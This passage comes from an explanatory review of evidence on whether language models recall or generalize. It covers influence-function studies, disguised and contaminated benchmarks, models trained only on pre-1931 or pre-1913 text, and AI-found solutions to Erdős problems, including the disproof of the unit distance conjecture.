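Here g(x) is the direction in which training on x moves the parameters, g(y) is the direction that raises the probability of y fastest, and H, the Hessian, is the table of curvatures of the training loss. A text has a large influence if training on it makes the output more probable. Multiplying by the inverse of H gives more weight to flat directions, where the rest of the training data constrains the parameters less.

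For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers again use approximations such as K-FAC. Ranking every training document for one question would still take about as much computation as training the model.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) gave each of two models from the company Cohere 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems. For each model, they ranked a sample of 5 million passages, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on its responses, then searched the 500 most influential passages for the answers.

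| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematics problems with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

For mathematics problems, influential passages often showed a method. Twenty of the problems asked for the slope of a line through two points. Passages that gave the procedure, as a formula or code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of these problems with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger.

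A passage that influenced a model's answer to one slope problem also tended to influence its answers to slope problems with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues found no such pattern for most factual questions, or for most control questions that looked like the mathematics problems but needed no reasoning. Individual passages also usually had less influence on mathematics answers than on factual ones, relative to how much information the answer contained. They conclude that the models learned procedures from many documents and applied them to new numbers.

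The missing answers are weaker evidence than the shared procedures, because an answer is unlikely to appear among the influential passages if hardly any passage contains it. When the researchers searched a random part of the sample, they found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, all outside the top 500, but a full answer for only one. For the slope problems and equations, they found answers to only three steps.

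The sample also covers a small part of the training data, so it could have missed a rare document with a large influence. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics. Contrary to their expectations, they found that influence in the larger model was slightly more concentrated in the top passages for mathematics than for facts.

### Facts without a source that states them

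Later work supports the broad contrast. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) summarises tracing studies as showing that support for knowledge looks more like memorization and support for reasoning looks more like generalization. However, it adds that influential training examples often make a factual answer more likely without stating the fact.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence functions against retraining. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported chosen facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact that only the full model had learned, 66% named just one of the two things the fact connects, for example Paris but not France, and 19% named both.

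Retraining also gave a mixed result. The researchers report that the full model gave correct answers for about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported well. The model trained on the filtered corpus got 261 of those wrong but still got about 400 right. The filters may have missed sentences that used other names. A model can also sometimes pick the right answer from what is generally likely, so a correct factual answer need not depend on any sentence that states the fact.

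Influence functions did better on some rules of grammar. Many of the sentences that lacked the target construction were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself".

These scores are estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns that they don't predict how large the effect of retraining would be, and that they can miss groups of redundant sentences that matter only together. Different methods can also give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the possibility that someone could choose the method that supports the claim they prefer about a source. A high influence score is therefore a good reason to examine a document, but by itself it is weak grounds for crediting or blaming the author.

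### When stored examples look like general rules

All these methods rely on the assumption that memory and general knowledge leave different traces. A dispute about how models learn verbs shows how easily that assumption can fail.

In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) compared the words GPT-2 predicted after different verbs as it trained. Its predictions after verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", began to differ from those after verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk", about 50 training steps before they differed between verbs within either group. For two other groups of verbs, both differences appeared at the same time. In a simple program that only counted words, differences between individual verbs appeared first. Jian and Manning took this as evidence that GPT-2 learns abstract categories before the habits of individual words.

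Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, reproduced the supposed sign of abstraction in programs that have no abstractions. Their simulated learner keeps a separate tally for each verb and shares nothing between verbs. It estimates the probability of a word t after a verb as

(times t has followed the verb + k) ÷ (observations of the verb + k × V)

where V is the number of words in the vocabulary, here 1,000. The constant k controls how cautiously the learner responds to each observation. With k at 0.1, differences between individual verbs came first in 98% of simulations. With k at 1, differences between groups came first in 70%, though the learner was still only storing counts.

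A cautious learner usually passes the test for groups before the test for individual verbs because its distances are tiny at first. The group test requires only that verbs be consistently closer to their own group than to the other, however small the distances, whereas the test for individual verbs requires the average distance to exceed a fixed threshold.

Houghton and Kapatsinski argue that the order in which GPT-2 learns can't show that it does more than store examples, though they don't claim that storing examples is all it does. They also argue that part of what makes "give" distinctive is what it shares with "sell", so a model that learns about "give" is already learning about the group. If the same parameters encode knowledge of the verb and of its group, there may be no separate trace of memory to find, and we would have to distinguish memory from generalization by what the model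 does with cases it has not seen.

In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language with 60 words in six categories of ten. Each sentence has one word from each category, in either of two permitted orders. A model that assigns equal probability to all 60 words at every position needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits to encode a sentence. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but has no information about which sentences were in its training data, needs 1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits. A model that needs fewer bits than this must have information about particular training sentences.

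Early in training, the models' figures for seen and unseen sentences fell together towards the baseline of 20.93 bits. A learner that stored only whole sentences could not have improved on the unseen ones. Later, the larger models went below the baseline on seen sentences and got worse on unseen ones. The change was gradual, but in this language researchers can calculate how much of a prediction the grammar can explain. Nobody can calculate the same baseline for English, so studies of real models rely on reference models or matched controls.

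Pham describes generalization as developing from memory. In his image generators, training on a few pictures creates a stable point around each one, and the model returns to that point when given a corrupted version of the picture. With more pictures, some stable points become blends that the model produces repeatedly even though they match no training picture. With still more, the separate points are replaced by a continuous range of new images. Pham varied the amount of training data, while Wang and colleagues followed models through training on a fixed amount, so their findings don't contradict each other.

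In Pham's experiments, the blends usually had high curvature, as memorized pictures did. He measured curvature with respect to changes in the picture, not the parameters, so his results don't directly test Merullo and colleagues' method. But they do mean that an output can have the internal signature of recall without being a copy of anything. On this view, clear copies can be identified at one end of a range, but evidence that a model used a memory-like process would not settle whether its output was new.

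## Tests that withhold or disguise the answer

A model can't recall an answer it never learned, and it is less likely to recall one if it doesn't recognise the question. Researchers therefore test models by disguising familiar problems, using problems whose answers appeared only after training, or training a model entirely on text written before the answer existed. A model that still succeeds must be using something other than memory of that answer, such as a general method, related facts or clues in the question.

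Failure is harder to interpret. A model may do worse on a disguised problem because it had relied on memory, or because the disguise made the problem harder.

### Disguised problems

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI on five scientific disputes. The researchers gave the model two rival explanations in each dispute and asked which was the reinterpretation, meaning the one that changed the concepts of the existing theory. Three disputes were historical, such as Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's theory of the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light. The researchers invented the other two. The model saw each dispute first with its names intact, then with every name replaced, and then with every name replaced and without the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. It answered twelve times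 in each condition. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dispute | Names shown | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented disputes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five (60 trials) | 87% | 48% | 53% |

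The researchers conclude that the model behaved as though it was recalling rather than judging on these disputes, and they don't claim this holds more widely.

The invented disputes count against even that conclusion. The model can't have read about them, yet replacing the names lowered its accuracy on them by 58 percentage points, compared with 25 for the three historical disputes together. If lost recall were the main cause, accuracy should have fallen more on the historical disputes. Replacing a name with an arbitrary label removes any clue in its meaning as well as its link to history. "Dust", for example, suggests something that dims light. Accuracy on the renamed invented disputes was also well below 50%, so something in them may have led the model to the wrong answer.

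The disguise may have failed for relativity, because the theory contains the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which is recognisable whatever letter stands for the speed. The 60 trials also repeat only five disputes, and another five could give quite different figures.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used a much lighter disguise. They altered programming problems so slightly that a person would ignore the changes. Their reasoning was that a memorized answer depends on the exact wording of the question, so performance should fall abruptly when the wording changes, whereas a general skill should decline gradually. They made progressively stronger changes to each problem, collected several answers at each level, and recorded

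sensitivity = largest fall in performance from one level of change to the next

Djiré and colleagues tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. StarCoder's developers had included the APPS benchmark in its training data, and the model's sensitivity on it reached 0.8, which gives the method some support. But sensitivity was low on two benchmarks that many researchers suspected of leaking into training data. It was below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws, and between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of bugs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other tests of program repair. They suggest that the models may have learned to solve these problems instead of memorizing them.

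They acknowledge that a high score can also mean that a model lacks the knowledge to handle the altered problem. A model may get a low score because it did badly on the original problems and had little performance to lose. Or it may have trained on many slightly different copies of a bug and its fix, in which case small changes to the wording might not stop it from recalling the fix.

### Benchmarks in the training data

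Developers usually call a benchmark contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test that OpenAI released in August 2024, was especially vulnerable to contamination. Its 500 tasks come from public bug reports in open-source software. The model has to write a fix that passes hidden tests, but the original programmers' fixes are also public.

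OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of what models remembered of these tasks. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per task, changing its approach as it went. All three models reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini reproduced the task description and the fix, including the line numbers, from little more than the task's identifier. GPT-5 had the correct fixes and could have revealed too much, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks.

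Faults in the benchmark provided a different kind of evidence. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required details that the task description never mentioned. A model that passes such a test has either guessed the missing detail or learned it elsewhere. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, a Django task, required a setting named "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this setting around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model still had to write working code, using what it remembered about how the setting should behave.

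These results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much of their scores came from memory. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder signs of memory, but it later withdrew that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because their tests accept incomplete fixes. A benchmark can therefore be largely free of contamination and still measure ability poorly.

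### Papers published after training

Questions that are newer than the model don't need to be disguised. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turns 30 neuroscience papers into research exercises. An AI agent receives a paper's general question. It then proposes a topic to investigate, proposes a study, and sees the result, repeating these steps until it is ready to draw conclusions. A program checks whether each proposal is close enough to a step in the original paper, and a language model grades the conclusions against the paper's own.

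Cui compared five models' results on papers published before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. Four models (o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did worse on the later papers, but DeepSeek-R1 did not. Cui takes the general drop as a sign that the models' apparent competence comes partly from memory.

The comparison divides only 30 papers into two groups, so the exception and some of the drops could be chance. The later papers may also have been harder, since the comparison does not control for difficulty. The exercise gives an agent credit for following the authors' path and counts a sensible study they did not run as a miss. Remembering the paper would therefore help an agent, even if it reasoned equally well about both groups. Cui leaves open whether the drop reflects a limit on reasoning or missing facts.

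The models' cutoffs range from June 2024 to September 2025, which would allow a better comparison. A paper from early 2025 is new to o3 but may have been in Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data. If both models did equally well on older papers but only o3 did worse on this one, the paper's difficulty would be a less likely explanation for the drop.

A model may succeed on a later paper because the finding was available before the publication date. The authors may have posted a draft or presented the work at a conference months earlier. Even if they did not, the result may follow from previous research. Suppose several papers show that a drug improves memory in mice, and a later one tests it in rats. A model could predict the outcome without having seen anything about the rat study. That would be reconstruction in the sense used here, and it would show a real but modest ability. A model can also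 be tested on problems that specialists have tried and failed to solve, because their solutions are less likely to be already available or to follow easily from previous research.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can withhold whole fields of knowledge from a model by training it only on historical text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same design and amount of computation, so differences between the two should come from the training text.

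The twin did better on average, especially on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The researchers suspect that errors in scanning old books explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, training on text from conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70%.

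Levine and colleagues then tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could write programs in Python. They gave historical models and modern twins of various sizes a few example programs, and counted how many problems each model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. A historical model wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign in that function to a minus sign.

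The researchers suggest that the model understood the idea of an inverse function. It can't have memorized the solution from a programming website, but the prompt contained nearly all of the solution. A model that copies an example with small random changes might also find the right change in 100 attempts, so how often the model made this change would be more informative than whether it ever did.

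### Leakage

Levine and colleagues found that talkie's training text included some later material, although they describe historical models as "contamination-free by construction". An earlier 7-billion-parameter version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the 13-billion-parameter model has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through wrong dates in library catalogues, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Newer scanning software that uses language models makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts. The researchers also used two Claude models to train talkie for conversation, which was another source of modern influence.

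Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured leakage more systematically. They trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They then asked several historical models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The strict score requires the correct year and some correct information that isn't already in the question. The relaxed score, in brackets, doesn't require the year.

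| Model, after training to follow instructions | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |

The low figures in the last column are only weak evidence against leakage. TypewriterLM gave a full answer for only about one in sixteen of the events its training data was supposed to cover, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked events too. Talkie's strict score for later events rounds to zero, although its developers had already found that it had learned about some of them.

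Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running serials. The library catalogue dated every volume to the year its series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

Collections without publication dates are even harder to filter by date. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a classical Chinese model on text written before 1840. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines, which placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Even after thorough cleaning, a new search found later material, including a medical classic with 2,741 editor's notes from 1924.

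Liu also looked for the cutoff in the model's behaviour by measuring how surprising historical records from each year were to the model, compared with a modern one. Records of events after 1840 were 1.38 times as surprising, relative to the modern model, as records of events up to 1820. But the rise began around 1820, where the main court records in the training data end. None of the behavioural tests revealed the contamination that Liu had already found in the books. A rise after the cutoff shows that most later text is missing from the training data, but the test could miss a few leaked pages.

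### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed an ambitious version of this experiment. Researchers would train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis presented the idea in New Delhi in February 2026 as a test of general AI, according to 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a newspaper report on early attempts.

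Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something similar with a model of 3.3 billion parameters trained on text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of experiments that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it a version of Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, which helped lead to general relativity. One of its answers was that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. Hla considers this close to the idea of light quanta, but reports no comparable answer about gravity. Most of the model's attempts failed, and it often seemed to imitate the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related.

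The answer about light is weak evidence of discovery. It lacks the central claim of the quantum theory, that the energy of each packet depends on the light's frequency. The model may also have adapted the answer from pre-1900 physics, which contained similar language. In 1897, for example, George Stokes described X-rays as a succession of independent pulses.

The training data raises a further doubt. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the documentation for one version of Hla's model, notes that the standard version's training data included some text from after 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* documents a version that Hla trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, to explain why older physics fails in cases such as the photoelectric effect. It lists a base model trained on 22 billion tokens, apparently the standard version. If a grader who knows modern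 physics decides which explanations earn a reward, the reward can steer the model towards the answer. The prompt can also point to the answer, because choosing which odd results need a new theory is a large part of the discovery.

Hla has also released *GPT-1905*, a model of the same size trained on text that includes Max Planck's early work. Asking both models the same questions could show how much those later ideas help, although *GPT-1905* was also trained on more text.

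Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a language model could not discover general relativity. Deduction applies known rules to a case, and induction infers a rule from many cases. Einstein had too few observations for induction, and nobody can deduce the starting assumptions of a theory. Zahavy therefore attributes the discovery to abduction, which means proposing a new explanation, and argues that language models have no mechanism for it. He accepts that a model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if someone supplied them.

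This argument is a good reason to test the assumptions and the derivation separately, but it doesn't establish that the first step is impossible. Scientific writing contains many examples of people proposing explanations from little data, and a model might learn to do the same by predicting that writing. Some evidence for Zahavy's concern comes from an experiment 张 describes, in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but produced a different, incorrect law for each planetary system. It was a specialised model of orbits, so the result may not apply to language models, but it suggests that a test of discovery should require the general law as well as correct predictions.

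A success with the 1911 cutoff would still be partly reconstruction. By then, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects. Mathematicians had worked out much of the geometry of curved space, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. The model would have to relate these ideas and findings to each other and find the equations that connect them. That would be strong evidence that it could go well beyond what it had read, though general relativity would be new only to the model. The test would also need much better control of leakage than anyone has shown so far, because one misdated textbook could contain the whole answer.

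If the current historical models failed to find general relativity, that would be very weak evidence that language models in general can't, because these models do poorly even on school science. On a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%, Luo and colleagues measured 27.9% for TypewriterLM and 35.6% for talkie before instruction training. A small modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 51.6%. The historical models were also trained mostly on English text, while Einstein published his early papers on relativity in German.

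Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would still be far behind the leading models of 2026. In the meantime, easier targets would be more informative. The researchers suggest testing whether talkie can arrive at inventions and ideas from shortly after its cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

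## Expert searches of the mathematical literature

A model trained only on old text can at best find what people have since learned. Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test because they have no known solution. Mathematicians can also check a proof without knowing where it came from, either by reading it or by translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a proof checker cannot show whether a proof is new. An accepted proof doesn't even show that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

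Much of the evidence comes from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands before he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom launched a website in 2023 to collect them. In August 2026 it listed 565 as solved and 652 as open, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). "Open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one, according to Feng, Trinh and colleagues' *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten of the problems listed as open.

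### The Aletheia study

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open. The agent's answer-checking component passed 212 of its answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded 200 of these and found the other 12 too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended.

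| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The 50 answers in the middle row were based on a reading of the question that Erdős did not intend, often one that made it trivial. In some cases the website had left out a condition, and in others Erdős himself had misstated the problem. A computer check would still have accepted a proof of the wrong statement.

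The slowest step was checking whether the remaining answers were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. The researchers at one point had nine solutions that looked new, then five when they first published the study in January 2026, and four in a version dated 5 February. The number fell each time because of what they found in the literature, not because of mathematical mistakes. The later version divides the 13 answers into four categories.

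| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found what seems to be the first correct solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | Did so for one part of a problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Found a solution that people later located in the literature | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Literature identification | Pointed to an existing published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

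Feng and colleagues claim novelty only for the first two categories, and they call even that an upper bound. Their experts think that none of the four solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises. For problem 654, Aletheia placed points on two perpendicular lines, at distances that are powers of 2 and powers of 3. The construction is so simple that the researchers wonder how carefully anyone had thought about the problem.

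Aletheia's solution to Problem 652 was new but relied heavily on earlier work, because the answer follows almost immediately from a published theorem about points and curves. Aletheia gave the wrong exponents for this theorem and cited a 1992 result that the researchers could not find. They substituted the correct exponents from a 1998 paper, and the rest of the argument held.

The best candidate for original work is problem 1051. It asks whether the sum

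1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

must be irrational when the whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on grow fast enough. Aletheia proved that it must. The proof uses a classical idea, but the researchers found no earlier argument that seemed to have inspired it directly. Mathematicians later worked with Aletheia and another Gemini system to extend the result into a research paper.

### Rediscovery and "subconscious plagiarism"

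Problem 397 concerns the number of ways to choose n things from 2n, written here as C(n). For example, C(2) is 6 and C(3) is 20. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many cases in which one product of these numbers equals another, with no number used twice. Aletheia found a formula that produces a new case for every whole number from 3 upwards. The first is

C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49)

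so the answer is no. GPT-5.2 Pro, combined with a proof system called Aristotle, later produced the same counterexample. Then it emerged that the problem was essentially one from a 2012 test used to select the Chinese team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. On a web forum that discusses the test, one person called it "too easy".

The agreement between the two systems is hard to interpret. If the formula is the natural one to try, both could have worked it out, but both could also have learned it from the same olympiad solution.

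Other sources were harder to find. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in a passing remark, and its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. A 2014 blog post by the mathematician Adam Sheffer contains essentially the solution to problem 659 but omits one geometric case.

Feng and colleagues searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for signs that it took these solutions directly from the literature, and found none. They concede that this can't rule out material the model learned in training or got through an intermediate source. They use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the danger that an AI reproduces knowledge from its training without attribution. The logs are also the model's own account of its work, so the absence of a source from them is only weak evidence that the model didn't use one.

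Calling a rediscovery "plagiarism" can suggest more than the evidence shows. A match with an older paper establishes only overlap. Plagiarism also requires that the model drew on the paper, and for most of the rediscoveries nobody knows whether it did.

Problem 935 is an exception, because the researchers could rule out one source. They first counted Aletheia's answer to part of this problem as new. After publication, Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's website, noticed that he had posted the same construction there on 20 November 2025, on the page for a related problem. His comment appeared after the underlying model's knowledge cutoff, and according to the logs, Aletheia had not opened the page. The researchers therefore moved the answer to "independent rediscovery", which reduced the count of new solutions from five to four. But they also describe the argument as well known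 to experts and about as hard as a graduate exercise, so Aletheia may well have rebuilt the proof from older material on the same equations.

A different internal model proved a stronger version of problem 75 using essentially the same argument as a 1982 paper by Erdős and two co-authors, without citing the paper. The researchers had difficulty establishing from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or copied it. They stopped trying when it turned out that the problem as stated was not the one Erdős had meant to ask.

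Feng and colleagues say that people rarely duplicate published results this often. They argue that this happens because many of these solutions are too simple to have attracted attention if a person had found them. They think it plausible that mathematicians had already found the solutions that still look new, perhaps as special cases of broader theorems, and never bothered to publish them. If so, the solutions are not new to the world, but a model could not have copied a proof that nobody wrote down.

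### Counting AI solutions

Amateurs using public chatbots had the same trouble. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, announced what they believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution of an unsolved Erdős problem, number 333. A few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had already identified the problem as solved.

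By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, a question about divisibility, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. Barreto, who also co-wrote the Aletheia study, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work. It appears to draw on ideas of the number theorist Carl Pomerance, as do the model's solutions to problems 401 and 729. The solution to 728 therefore seems to be new, although its method was largely known.

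The solution to problem 1196 was a more significant result. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Barreto and Price resolved it in a May 2026 paper with Terence Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman and other established mathematicians. An overlooked source is less likely with these coauthors than it was for problem 333, but still possible.

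The mathematician Terence Tao also started a public register of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Its entries range from short proofs that AI systems found alone, mostly by standard techniques, to modifications of existing solutions. For many of the short proofs, someone later found a very similar published result. In their survey of the field, Feng and colleagues counted eight problems that language models had apparently been the first to solve in full, and two that they had solved in part. They also listed four problems (281, 333, 397 and 1026) for which people had announced new AI solutions and then discovered older ones.

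Problem 281 is on both lists. A published solution existed, but the AI's argument is different, and the survey still counts it as novel. The totals therefore depend on whether "new" describes the answer or the argument.

They also depend on what counts as a problem. In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that these were nine formal statements belonging to seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. The other statements were variants, separate parts or readings of an ambiguous question.

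Much larger totals exist, but they are weaker evidence. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) collected all 32,944 mathematics papers posted to the arXiv preprint site between 1 March and 20 August 2026. Of these, 1,712 disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution by AI. The survey identified 717 records of named open problems among these 1,712 papers and classed 510 as fully resolved, 329 by a proof and 181 by a disproof. A language model assigned these labels from the authors' own descriptions, with no independent check of the mathematics. In the Aletheia study, careful searching removed more than half of the nine solutions that had once looked new. The survey does not show how many of its 510 resolutions would remain after the same kind of search.

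### The disproof of the unit distance conjecture

Neglected problems are the ones most likely to have forgotten solutions. The unit distance problem was never neglected. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that points in a square grid give about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the exponent always approaches 1.

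On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a simpler version, with their individual reactions, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They show that, for arbitrarily large n, some arrangements of n points have at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances, where ε is fixed and above zero. They calculate an ε of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but the conjecture rules out any fixed ε above zero.

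The model is very unlikely to have copied this disproof. Noga Alon, who heard Erdős lecture on the problem several times, believes that every mathematician in the field had thought about it. Erdős offered $500 for a solution, and most experts expected the conjecture to be true, so a published counterexample would have been hard to miss. A problem's age alone is weaker evidence that no earlier solution exists. Feng and colleagues mention that a 1947 paper contains a counterexample to Erdős problem 707, published decades before he posed it. But the unit distance problem was famous for most of its history, and the nine mathematicians traced the ingredients of the proof without finding a complete earlier version.

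They did find most of the ingredients. The points of Erdős's grid can be written as numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. A circle of radius 5 around the origin passes through 12 of these points, including (3, 4) and (5, 0), and shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 puts them at distance 1 from the origin. Erdős obtained more pairs at unit distance by using radii whose squares have more prime factors. The new proof instead keeps the primes fixed and replaces the grid with larger and larger number systems, called number fields, in which a single prime can split into many factors.

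| Part of the argument | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Building point sets from whole numbers in a number field | Erdős's grid is the simplest case |
| Using a counting argument to find suitable numbers in a field | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, for another purpose |
| Infinite towers of fields that remain well behaved | Golod and Shafarevich |
| Towers in which chosen primes split completely | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |
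| Letting the degree (size) of the fields grow | Sphere packing and error-correcting codes, in high dimensions |
| Letting the degree grow to place points in a plane | New |

The new step was not obvious. Will Sawin explains that the most natural generalisation, which uses one larger field and more and more primes, gives exactly Erdős's bound again. That calculation gives no reason to think that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried and failed to build a counterexample from fields of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow but found the idea intimidating. He adds that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

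Timothy Gowers proposes a rough way to measure how far a proof lies from existing knowledge. Suppose experts could reconstruct it in time t if someone gave them a hint of k bits. Without the hint, they could try all 2ᵏ possible hints, so the difficulty is something like

2ᵏ + t

For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's construction, and to try fields of increasing degree with primes of limited size. Sawin, who suggested the last hint, thought an expert would probably need more help. But Gowers suspects that the full list is fairly short, because so many of the ideas were already in the literature. He guesses that a celebrated human proof about a related problem, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would need a much longer list.

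Gowers admits that this is speculation. The measure also has to allow for surprise. "Look for a counterexample" takes one bit to state, but it would have been worth much more than one bit to people who were sure none existed.

His colleagues drew different lessons. Arul Shankar concluded that current models are capable of "original ingenious ideas". Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a suitable group of experts could have found a counterexample with about as much effort as they spent studying this one, if anyone had given them a reason to look. These views are compatible, because a result can be new even if experts could have found it. Wood's claim can no longer be tested, since the experts have seen the answer.

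### Later solutions of open problems

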